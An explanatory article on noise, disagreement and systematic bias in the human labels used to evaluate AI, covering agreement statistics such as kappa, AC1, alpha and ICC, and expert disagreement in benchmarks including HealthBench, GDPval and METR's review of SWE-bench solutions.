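# Noise, disagreement and systematic preferences in the human labels used to evaluate AI

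## What is a human ground-truth label, and how is agreement measured?

A ground-truth label is the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or score an AI system. Sometimes a computer can supply it, for example by computing a sum or running a program's tests. For most open-ended work, a person has to read the item (an answer, a pair of answers, a code change) and judge it. That person is a reviewer, also called an annotator, rater or grader in research papers.

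Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe alongside blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot answers that an occasional dose is usually fine and suggests checking with a pharmacist. One physician passes the answer, but another fails it because the chatbot never asked about kidney disease. The benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, allows only one label per item, so its makers must record a pass, record a fail or drop the item. The published score will look equally exact whichever they choose. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) studies such disagreements in physicians' labels for AI answers to health questions.

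Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) point out in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* that benchmark makers usually release one set of labels and presume it correct. Many never make clear whether more than one person labelled each item. On one well-known test of social common sense, people score 90 percent or lower. But people also wrote the answer key, so the shortfall may reflect disagreement between people rather than mistakes.

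Answer keys are only one use of human labels. Developers also show reviewers two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model on those choices. The reward model scores answers, and its scores guide the training of another model. Developers also use human labels to check LLM judges, which are language models that grade AI outputs in place of a person. For all of these uses, reviewers often follow a rubric, a written guide to what earns each score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) reproduces a rubric for grading how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" earns 0, and a goal that names the tutorial and the five assigned articles earns 2. Anything in between earns 1, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about which goals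 belong there.

### A model of how a label comes about

Survey researchers and psychologists have long treated an answer on a form as a measurement, with a true value underneath and error on top. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply the idea to labelling and split the error into parts:

observed label = true value + item difficulty + stable reviewer tendency + situational noise

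Item difficulty comes from the item itself and affects everyone who reads it. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves any reader unsure whether the bird or the cage can talk. A stable reviewer tendency affects one person's labels consistently across items and days. In one illustration, a reviewer with medical knowledge twice marks a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as true, and another reviewer twice marks it as false. Situational noise, from tiredness or distraction, makes the same person label the same claim differently on two occasions.

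Because a label such as "pass" is a category, not a number, the sum sets a reviewer's underlying propensity to give the correct label, and a standard statistical function converts that propensity into a probability. Disagreement therefore identifies items of middling difficulty but misses those that fool almost everyone. If two independent reviewers each have a 95 percent chance of labelling an item correctly, they disagree about 10 percent of the time. On a harder item, where each has a 50 percent chance, they disagree half the time. When each has only a 10 percent chance, they agree 82 percent of the time, nearly always on the wrong label.

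The model so far assumes that each item has one true label. In a second version, Chew and colleagues let each reviewer have their own true label, made up of a shared value plus that reviewer's stable way of reading the item. For example, one reviewer calls the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive on both occasions, another calls it inoffensive on both, and each stands by the judgment when asked later. At least one of them is wrong under the first version, but neither is wrong under the second, where an error is a label that the reviewer would reject after careful thought.

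Data can help decide whether to treat the consensus label or each reviewer's own later verdict as the truth. Chew and colleagues tested both on 500 sentence pairs, where four reviewers decided whether one sentence follows from the other and explained each choice. Two months later, the same four people judged the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. With the consensus label as the truth, errors varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the underlying scale), less between reviewers (0.30) and least between rounds (0.22). With each reviewer's own later verdict as the truth, errors varied far more between reviewers (1.19) than between items (0.05). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus, although part of that link is built in because the researchers derived ambiguity from the labels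 themselves. Yet reviewers were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones.

Chew and colleagues also found that some pairs of reviewers accepted each other's reasoning more readily than other pairs did, and concluded that individual truths describe this dataset better. That conclusion is reasonable but far from settled. Four people is a very small sample for estimating how much people vary, and the researchers concede that a shared shortcut or a difference in expertise could produce the same pattern as several valid readings.

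### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, a book on professional judgment, Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "noise" to mean variation between judgments that ought to be identical. In one study of criminal courts, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences given by two randomly chosen judges for the same case differed by 3.5 years.

Sibony and Sunstein divide the variation into three kinds by imagining two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. One judge gives higher sentences on average, which is level noise. The same judge would sentence a little differently on a bad day, which is occasion noise. The two would also rank the defendants differently, since the tough judge goes easy on certain offences and the lenient one is less lenient when the victim was vulnerable. This is pattern noise, which they find is often the largest of the three.

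Level noise corresponds to the stable reviewer tendency in Chew and colleagues' model, occasion noise to situational noise, and pattern noise to the personal reading of particular items that the model's second version adds. The match is loose because occasion noise counts as part of pattern noise in the book's formulas, which *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) sets out. The parts combine as squares: total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². A panel with level noise of 3 points and pattern noise of 4 has total noise of 5, not 7. Item difficulty has no counterpart, because an effect that is the same for every reviewer is not noise in this sense.

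The definition behind any reported figure for "pattern noise" also needs checking. Kejriwal and colleagues first compute it as the spread of the items' average labels. They show that this gives about 0.49 even when every reviewer agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. They add a modified formula that gives zero under perfect agreement. Results from either formula can't be compared with figures based on the book's definition.

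These distinctions also apply to language models that label in place of people. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) compared four models on three collections of text. The models were almost unanimous where the answer was clear, but on regulatory text the pair that agreed least did so barely more than chance. Because of pattern noise, no model was the most cautious throughout, so a developer could not ensure the most cautious labels by choosing one model.

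### Which errors averaging removes

Suppose an answer deserves 6 points out of 10, and five reviewers give it 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Four of them are wrong, but their errors are random, meaning they have no common direction, and the average is still 6. Now suppose the answer is long, and all five reviewers add a point because they like long answers. The scores become 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the average rises to 7. The extra point is a systematic error, and adding more reviewers with the same preference would not remove it.

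If reviewers' independent errors are typically 2 points, averaging *n* reviewers typically leaves a random error of 2/√*n* points, which is 1 point with four reviewers and 0.2 with a hundred. Averaging does not reduce a bias of 1 point that all the reviewers share. The expected squared error is the square of the shared bias plus the square of the remaining random error, so it falls from 5 with one reviewer to 1.04 with a hundred, and cannot fall below 1.

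Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on which labels are averaged. A strict reviewer is strict in every label, so averaging a thousand of their labels preserves the strictness, while averaging across many reviewers, some strict and some lenient, removes most of it. The design of an evaluation can also change whether an error is random or systematic. LLM judges often favour whichever answer they see first, and repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't remove that preference. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, recommends shuffling the order so that the preference helps each answer equally often and averages out. A preference for some quality of the answers themselves can't be averaged out this way.

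### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

When at least two reviewers label the same items, the obvious measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same label. It can be high by chance alone when one label dominates. Two reviewers who never read the items, and who each pass 90 percent of them at random, will agree on about 82 percent.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this free agreement:

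kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two reviewers would agree if each labelled at random, with their own label frequencies. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

For example, two reviewers might check 100 answers for a safety problem and agree on 90. The table compares a batch where flags are rare with one where they are common, assuming the ten disagreements split evenly.

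| | Flags are rare | Flags are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 5 | 45 |
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Chance that the other reviewer confirms a flag | 50% | 90% |

In the rare-flag batch, each reviewer flags 10 answers, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. In the other batch, each reviewer flags 50, so chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

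The second pair of reviewers need not be better than the first, because kappa also depends on how many of the answers have a problem. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of the real problems and correctly pass 95 percent of the sound answers, with independent mistakes. If half the answers in a batch have a problem, their expected kappa is 0.81. If only 5 percent do, the same reviewers' expected kappa is 0.45. Comparing kappas across datasets with different shares of flagged items is therefore mostly a mistake.

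Kappa can be zero even when reviewers agree almost all the time. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where two people checked the output of an automated pipeline and found the vast majority of it correct. In subsets where one of them gave every item the same label, kappa was exactly 0.000, because observed agreement always equals chance agreement in that case.

Statisticians call this a paradox, and some treat the low value as an artefact to correct. The usual alternative is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks instead of growing as one label comes to dominate. AC1 is 0.88 for the rare-flag batch and 0.80 for the other, the reverse of their order under kappa. The gap between kappa and AC1 is as wide in real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 reviewers graded documents from a search engine. When asked whether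 a document fully resolved the query, they answered "yes" only 11.8 percent of the time. Kappa on that question was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

But the low kappa partly reflects a real problem. The last row of the table shows that when flags are rare, an item flagged by one reviewer has only a 50% chance of being flagged by a second. This matters to anyone who cares about the rare label, as most safety evaluators do, and an AC1 of 0.88 does not show it. The same 0.88 is reassuring for someone who only needs to know whether most labels would stay the same on a second reading. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected coefficients because nearly every refusal label is "no" in some of its settings.

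### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa needs the same two reviewers on every item, and it treats a 1 against a 2 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Large labelling projects rarely fit that mould. Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of reviewers, tolerates missing labels and can weigh disagreements by their size:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

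With two reviewers, unordered labels and no missing ones, it is nearly equal to kappa, so it has the same problem with rare labels. On the rare-flag batch above, it is 0.45.

In an example from Fang and colleagues, a language model and a human expert scored ten student goals with the 0-to-2 rubric. They matched on three and differed by one point on seven, so the average squared difference was 0.7. Pairing all twenty scores at random would give an average of 0.9, so alpha is 1 − 0.7/0.9 = 0.22. Alpha does not measure the direction of disagreement, but the list of scores shows that the model gave the higher score in all seven cases. Because this error was systematic, it could be fixed, and alpha reached 0.894 after Fang and colleagues repeatedly revised the model's instructions.

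For scores on a numerical scale, many researchers instead use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from reviewers or chance. It has several variants, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, stresses that they measure different things. If one reviewer scores three items 5, 6 and 7 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, a variant that measures consistency is perfect, but one that measures absolute agreement is not. Variants also differ in whether they describe one reviewer's score or the average of a panel, which can change the result considerably. In the study by Schmidt and colleagues, alpha for a single grade was 0.571, below the level that Krippendorff considers reliable, while the intraclass correlation for panel averages of the same grades was 0.802, which is good by common guidelines.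 A standard formula for averaging three reviewers, 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*), turns 0.571 into 0.80.

The intraclass correlation depends on how much the items vary in quality, much as kappa depends on label frequencies. If reviewer error has a variance of 1 and the items' true quality has a variance of 4, the correlation is 0.8. If the same reviewers rate answers that are all about equally good, with a variance of 0.25, it is 0.2. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports a negative correlation among experts who rated AI-written research plans. Its possible explanations include too little difference between the plans, poor reviewer training and real ambiguity, and the coefficient alone is not enough to distinguish them.

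Fixed pass marks are doubtful because these coefficients vary with the mix of labels. On the most common scale, from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, a kappa above 0.41 is "moderate" and one above 0.61 is "substantial", so the same reviewers would get different grades for the two batches in the table. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that the scale has no authority for AI evaluation and proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system is deployed. Requiring more agreement when the stakes are higher is sensible, but alpha also varies with the mix of labels. All of the coefficients measure only agreement within the panel, so reviewers who share a mistake will score well.

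Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 report no chance-corrected agreement. Caban picked the papers to cover known failures, so the proportion in the whole field may well be lower. When two reviewers assign yes-or-no labels, evaluators can easily provide this information by publishing the four counts used to calculate agreement, from which readers can compute percent agreement, kappa and AC1.

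## How often do expert reviewers disagree about AI outputs?

Experts who grade the same AI output agree almost perfectly on some tasks and barely more than chance would predict on others. Agreement seems to depend less on their profession than on what they are asked to judge. Experts can easily agree on whether a spreadsheet contains a stated figure, but find it much harder to agree on which of two reports is better.

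### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled AI work with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because a few outputs from the model Grok contained its name.

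Agreement averaged 70.8 percent between two experts and 65.7 percent between an automated grader and the experts, with half credit when one verdict was a tie and the other a preference. Two graders choosing at random would score at least 50 percent under this rule, so the experts achieved at most 42 percent of the possible improvement over chance, and the automated grader at most 31 percent. The grader's five-point shortfall is at least about a quarter of the experts' improvement over chance.

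Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable for their data because the scores are ordered (loss, tie, win). This is a weak reason, since both coefficients have versions for ordered scores. The lack of a correction for chance agreement matters for their finding that experts agree most about the weakest models. They plausibly attribute this to weak models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but chance agreement also rises when one side nearly always wins, which could produce the same pattern.

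*Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark of remote work projects, reports that evaluators judging as a reasonable client would agreed 94.4 percent of the time on whether an AI's work was acceptable. The same evaluators agreed only 56.9 percent of the time when they compared two AI deliverables and could call a tie. Directly opposite preferences were rare, at 5.9 percent, so in most disagreements one evaluator called a tie and another preferred one of the deliverables.

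Scores can diverge further when reviewers also choose the criteria. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, gave three trained graders the same ten AI answers to business-school case questions. Each grader had the instructor's solution, wrote a rubric and scored the answer against that rubric. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and the scores for one answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Yet the same graders found all of the benchmark's automatically generated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable, even though they would have written different ones.

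### Medicine, mental health and education

*MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 "skills", reusable packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of medical research task. Two experts tried out each skill, scored it from 0 to 100 and placed it in one of four categories, from ready for production to rejected. They chose the same category for 28 skills and were at least two categories apart on 19. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by 50.6 at most. The intraclass correlation for a single expert's score was 0.300, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.49.

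Part of this disagreement probably comes from the study's design. The experts did not train together before they started, and "Expert 1" was two people who divided the skills between them.

Hou and colleagues also compare the experts with their automated audit, which had an intraclass correlation of 0.449 with the experts' consensus. They present this as better than the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.30. But the consensus score averages two experts' scores, so it contains less noise than either one alone. A third expert as reliable as the first two would be expected to reach about 0.36 against the consensus, and the audit's lead over that figure is well within the statistical uncertainty. On release categories, the experts agreed with each other more (weighted kappa 0.270) than the audit agreed with their consensus (0.215).

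Some coefficients look much higher because they describe the reliability of a panel's average rating. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and treatment advice from AI models and doctors. The intraclass correlation for the panel's average, *R*, was 0.940 for Western diagnoses and 0.748 for advice on how to take a medicine. The corresponding values for one expert, calculated as *R*/(5 − 4*R*), are about 0.76 and 0.37. A single expert's rating of the medicine advice is therefore not much more reliable than a single rating in MedSkillAudit.

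A carefully prepared rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric to rate AI answers about mental health. They disagreed most on the items that mattered most for safety. On one factor, alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than would be expected by chance.

Disagreement can also be larger than the effect being studied. The two experts in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* differed by 0.67 points on average when they scored the same output, while adding skills to the AI models raised the average expert score by only 0.39 points. Averaging over many outputs could still reveal a difference of that size, but the sample was small.

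*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between two education specialists after several rounds of joint calibration. The specialists rated how well people handled conflict and managed a project in group chats with AI teammates. Although they rated the people and not the AI, applying a rubric to a long conversation is similar work to grading a chatbot. Both specialists rated about a quarter of the 373 conversations, and kappa ranged from 0.45 to 0.64. For the scores from 1 to 4, these figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the version of kappa used penalises a one-point difference only a ninth as much as a three-point difference and leaves out any conversation that either specialist considered impossible to score.

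### Near-unanimity on factual checks

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) found almost no disagreement between expert reviewers in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks that depend on visual material such as blueprints and radiographs. Three experts independently graded one AI deliverable for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had made it. They marked each rubric criterion as a pass or a fail, and any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8 percent of the time. Chance agreement was about 57.6 percent, so the result can't be explained by one verdict being much more common than the other. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.996.

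Singh and colleagues attribute the agreement to the rubrics, in which each criterion states an expected value, a tolerance or some other checkable property. For this test, they kept the more heavily weighted criteria and dropped some redundant passes, so agreement on minor formatting checks may differ.

A more important limit is that all three experts worked from the same rubric, written by another professional who had already decided what a good deliverable must contain. A second professional reviewed each task, but Singh and colleagues did not measure whether two professionals would write similar rubrics. Patel and colleagues' graders wrote their own, and their scores were often far apart. A factual rubric therefore reduces disagreement between graders partly by moving the contestable decisions to the writing of the rubric, which the 99.8 percent figure does not cover.

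### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

MKA ranks at the top of these figures, HealthBench somewhere in the middle (its physicians disagree in 22.5 percent of cases) and GDPval lower. This order means little, because the percentages depend on how many verdicts are available, how often reviewers use each one and whether near misses earn credit.

| Source | Decision | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Chance-corrected agreement |
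|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Pass or fail on one criterion | 99.8% | 57.6% | 0.996 |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Accept or reject the work | 94.4% | Depends on the acceptance rate | 0.89 if evaluators accept half, 0.04 if they accept 3% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Win, tie or loss, with half credit | 70.8% | At least 50% | At most 0.42 |
| *Remote Labor Index* | First better, tie or second better | 56.9% | 33% | 0.36 |
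| Hou and colleagues | One of four release categories | 37.3% | Not reported | 0.270, with partial credit |

The 94.4 percent agreement in the second row could reflect strong agreement beyond chance or almost none, depending on how often evaluators accept the work. The same problem arose in *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), which compared one expert with an AI judge on the analysis of biological images. The two agreed on 97 percent of the critical items, but kappa was only 0.52 because just 8 of the 221 items failed.

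Measured agreement also depends on the scoring rule. *Remote Labor Index* counts only exact matches in its three-way comparisons, which gives 56.9 percent agreement. Under GDPval's half-credit rule, the same verdicts would give about 75 percent, assuming that the 5.9 percent of opposite preferences is also a share of pairs. The *Remote Labor Index* evaluators would then appear to agree more than GDPval's experts.

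### When maintainers review accepted code again

Another way to measure disagreement is to show reviewers work that has already passed review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in March 2026 in a study of SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark gives AI models real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on their solutions. METR wanted to know how many of the solutions that pass the tests would also satisfy the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes enter the code.

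Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously merged into their code. METR did not tell them which changes came from people. The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human changes (about 68 percent).

The other 32 percent reflects more than noise. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and the problems were old, so a project's standards may have changed since the original decision. But some maintainers may have recognised code that was already in their project, which would make acceptance more likely. METR gave each change to only one maintainer, so the study cannot show how often two maintainers would disagree today.

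METR uses the 68 percent as a baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's changes, the adjusted score is 34/0.68 = 50 percent. METR counts changes that fail the tests as rejected. It doesn't adjust the test scores, because all of the human changes pass the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

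The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 decisions. Its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/47), or 6.8 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 13 points either way. A raw score of 34 percent becomes 62 percent if the true baseline is 55 percent, and 42 percent if it is 81 percent. This range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 47 decisions as independent and only four people made them.

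METR's published intervals leave this uncertainty out. Including it would raise the standard error of the 24.2-point gap from 2.7 points to about 4.3. The ranking of the models would not change, because every model's score is divided by the same number.

The gap between tests and maintainers also remains after adjustment. The two published gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23 percent. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55 percent and about 30 points with a baseline of 81 percent. It would disappear only if the baseline were near 40 percent.

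It is less clear that reviewer noise lowers every score by the same factor. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32 percent of good changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10 percent of bad changes, a raw score of 34 percent would mean that about 41 percent of the model's changes were good, rather than 50 percent. The correction could also be too small. The human changes had already been reviewed and revised, whereas the AI models had one attempt, so an acceptable AI change may be closer to the borderline than an acceptable human one. If maintainers accepted only half of the good AI changes and none of the bad ones, the same 34 percent would mean that 68 percent were good.

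METR's data can't separate these possibilities, but a second analysis makes it less likely that noise explains the whole gap. The maintainers had also rated how far each change had progressed towards being acceptable, and METR counted ratings above 80 percent as passes. About 85 percent of the human changes met this standard, so the scores needed less correction, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores. All five models are now more than a year old, so the gap may differ for current ones.

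### What agreement depends on

Reviewers agree most when a criterion describes something they can check. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two annotators judging whether AI images of a Kasavu saree avoided "heavy embellishment" agreed only 58 percent of the time, because each had to decide how much embellishment was heavy. The paper recommends that criteria include the concrete visual signs community members use. That would probably help, although someone would still have to choose the signs.

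Reviewers also agree less about items closer to the borderline. METR's maintainers rated many of the human-written changes they rejected as more than 80 percent of the way to acceptance. A slightly more lenient reviewer could accept such a change but would still reject one that breaks the program.

MedSkillAudit shows that closeness to a cut-off doesn't fully explain why experts disagree. The two experts chose different categories for all 15 academic-writing skills but for only one of the 15 protocol-design skills, even though the protocol-design skills had an average score of 86.2, just above the cut-off of 85 for production. Average scores are also a poor guide to which items are borderline. An average of 65 may mean that both experts found a skill mediocre, or that one gave it 90 and the other 40.

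There is less direct evidence about how the amount reviewers have to look up affects their agreement. An MKA criterion already contains the expected answer, whereas a GDPval expert may need to consult as many as 17 reference files before choosing between two deliverables. *Remote Labor Index*, which gave evaluators at most 20 minutes to accept or reject a piece of work, expects agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex and suggests that more experienced evaluators and more time could offset this. These tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of looking things up. A direct test would give two groups of experts the same deliverables, supply only one group with the relevant facts, and compare how often the experts in each group agree.

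## Why do reviewers disagree?

Reviewers can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the instructions or the item left something unspecified, because they value different things, or because a person's judgment changes from day to day. Each cause needs a different remedy. In the earlier ibuprofen example, one physician passed the chatbot's answer and another failed it because the chatbot never asked about kidney disease. Any of these causes could explain their disagreement.

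| Cause | How it could split the two physicians | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Execution mistake | One skimmed the answer or clicked the wrong button | Attention checks, a simpler form, a second look |
| Ambiguous instructions | The rubric asks for a "safe" answer but does not mention follow-up questions | A rule that settles the case |
| Missing information | The question leaves out the patient's age and medical history | More detail in the item |
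| Difference of values | One worries more about rare harms, the other about giving a usable answer | A decision about whose judgment the label should represent |
| Change over time | The stricter physician would have passed the same answer that morning | Repeated items, breaks, random order |

*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) reviews lists of causes, which are similar but categorize the causes differently. The causes also overlap. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that clarifying an ambiguous rule often means making a choice about values. For example, a rule that safe answers must ask about other illnesses would also determine how much rare harms count.

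### Physicians' labels in HealthBench

HealthBench is a large test of AI answers to health questions. Physicians read a conversation and judge whether the AI's answer meets a written criterion, for example one about emergency referrals or asking for missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas) analyses 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one conversation, one answer and one criterion. About 94 percent of cases were judged by exactly two physicians.

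Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model divides the variance of the labels into three parts. The physician's identity, which captures how strict each physician is overall, accounts for 2.4 percent. The criterion accounts for 15.8 percent, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8 percent is a residual, which they interpret as pattern noise and occasion noise.

That interpretation overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the case being labeled. Suppose every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and that another fails it. These labels contain no noise, but the model counts the variation between them as residual because neither the physician nor the criterion explains it.

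Borgohain and Mariathas do not estimate how much of the residual is of this kind, but their published figures allow a rough calculation. If a share *p* of physicians would pass a case, the variance of a single label on that case is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that two physicians disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The variance within cases is therefore half the disagreement rate. Two physicians disagree about 22 percent of the time, so about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18 is within cases, and the other 0.07 is between cases.

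| Part of the variance | Size | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician (published) | 0.004 | 2.4% |
| Criterion (published) | 0.029 | 15.8% |
| Residual, within cases (calculated) | 0.106 | about 58% |
| Residual, between cases (calculated) | 0.042 | about 23% |

So more than a quarter of the residual comes from differences between answers, and physicians see those differences in the same way. Noise in Kahneman's sense is still the largest part, but it makes up about 58 percent of the total rather than 82 percent. Two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ 36 percent of the time, so the same figures imply a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.39.

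The remaining noise is harder to explain. The length of the answer and the wording of the criterion explain almost none of the disagreement, and no two medical specialties differ reliably. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate a physician's settled view of a case from a passing one.

### Missing information

HealthBench's best clue to why physicians disagree is a separate set of labels, in which physicians sorted some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Uncertainty was reducible if it came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and irreducible if medicine has no clear answer. Physicians disagreed on 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4 percent with only irreducible uncertainty and 28.0 percent with reducible uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while irreducible uncertainty left them almost unchanged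 (odds ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

The physicians were judging answers rather than treatments, which helps explain the second result. Two physicians who don't know whether a treatment works can still agree that a good answer should mention the uncertainty. But if the question omits the patient's age, they may each imagine a different patient and so disagree about the answer.

Borgohain and Mariathas note that these categories explain only about 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement, and expect most disagreement to remain even with better-written questions. They are probably right, but better questions may help more than one would expect from the 3.4 percent figure. If filling the gaps lowered disagreement on the affected cases from 28.0 to 13.2 percent, total disagreements in this part of the data would fall by about 31 percent.

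This assumes that the gaps cause the disagreement, which the data cannot establish. Questions with missing context may also have criteria that are harder to apply. Of HealthBench's seven themes, the one about seeking context had the most disagreement, at 30.0 percent.

An experiment in *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gives more direct but weaker support. It gave reviewers follow-up questions and answers that spelled out what a user wanted. Agreement rose among LLM judges, but only sometimes among people. Human agreement was much higher on pairs where one answer met more of the stated needs than the other. Extra information seems to help people agree mainly when it gives them a reason to choose one of the answers.

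### Ambiguous instructions

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tests how much labels depend on the instructions. The same language model labeled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, under six different definitions of each category. Some definitions were a sentence or two long. The longest one for harassment ran to more than 300 lines, with decision rules and worked examples.

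Labels based on different definitions of hate speech differed on at most 20 conversations per 1,000, compared with between 209 and 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. Non-violent crime can include offenses from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, and a short definition does not specify which crimes count. Two careful people with different ideas of "non-violent crime" could disagree just as often without either making a mistake.

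Berlin and Swanda also gave the long definitions to four human reviewers, and compared three of them with three language models that had the same documents. On non-violent crime, the three people did not all choose the same label for 301 conversations per 1,000, compared with 84 for the models. The gap was much smaller on hate speech (23 against 13.5) and negligible on harassment (43.4 against 37.9, a difference of two conversations in the sample).

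The researchers then examined all 91 cases where most of the people and most of the models disagreed about whether a user intended harm. They found two patterns in the human labels:

- Reviewers chose a single category when several applied. For example, they filed a conversation under financial harm and did not also mark it as non-violent crime.
- Reviewers reacted to alarming content without working through the rules. They flagged death threats with no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures.

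Both are closer to mistakes in applying the document than to ambiguity in it, because it had already settled these cases. A form with a separate yes-or-no question for each category would probably prevent much of the first problem. Berlin and Swanda expect training to reduce the second, but they think retraining everyone whenever the rules change is too expensive. They prefer to have language models apply the rules while people decide what the rules should be.

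They attribute the mistakes to the definitions, which they believe are too long for a person to hold in mind. This is plausible but untested, since nobody labelled the conversations using a short definition. The study's largest reported gain was a 57-fold fall in disagreement between language models, not people, when they used detailed definitions.

Detailed rules can also create ambiguity. When Berlin and Swanda tried the long definitions on real ChatGPT conversations, most of the remaining disagreements they checked between leading models involved two conflicting provisions. For example, a message might violate a rule about slurs but fall under an exception for educational material.

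Criteria written for a particular item avoid some of this disagreement. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that LLM judges agreed far more on HealthBench criteria written for one question than on generic criteria shared between questions. However, a specific criterion helps only if its author anticipated the error.

Language models can help developers find the rules that need work. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models disagreed with each other much more on texts that had divided people, and small changes to the prompt were more likely to change their labels on those texts. Carelessness by individual reviewers wouldn't produce that pattern, so the cause is probably the text or the instructions. A developer still has to read the items to find out which.

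### Mistakes and values in safety ratings

Mistakes and differences in values are hardest to tell apart when each item has only two or three labels. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected many more. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States, recruited from different age and ethnic groups, each rated the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each person answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a "yes" to any of them made the overall label "unsafe".

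Under this rule, a reviewer who wrongly answers "yes" to each question 2 percent of the time would flag about 28 percent of safe conversations, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28).

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This step partly confuses values with mistakes, because someone might sincerely consider every conversation safe.

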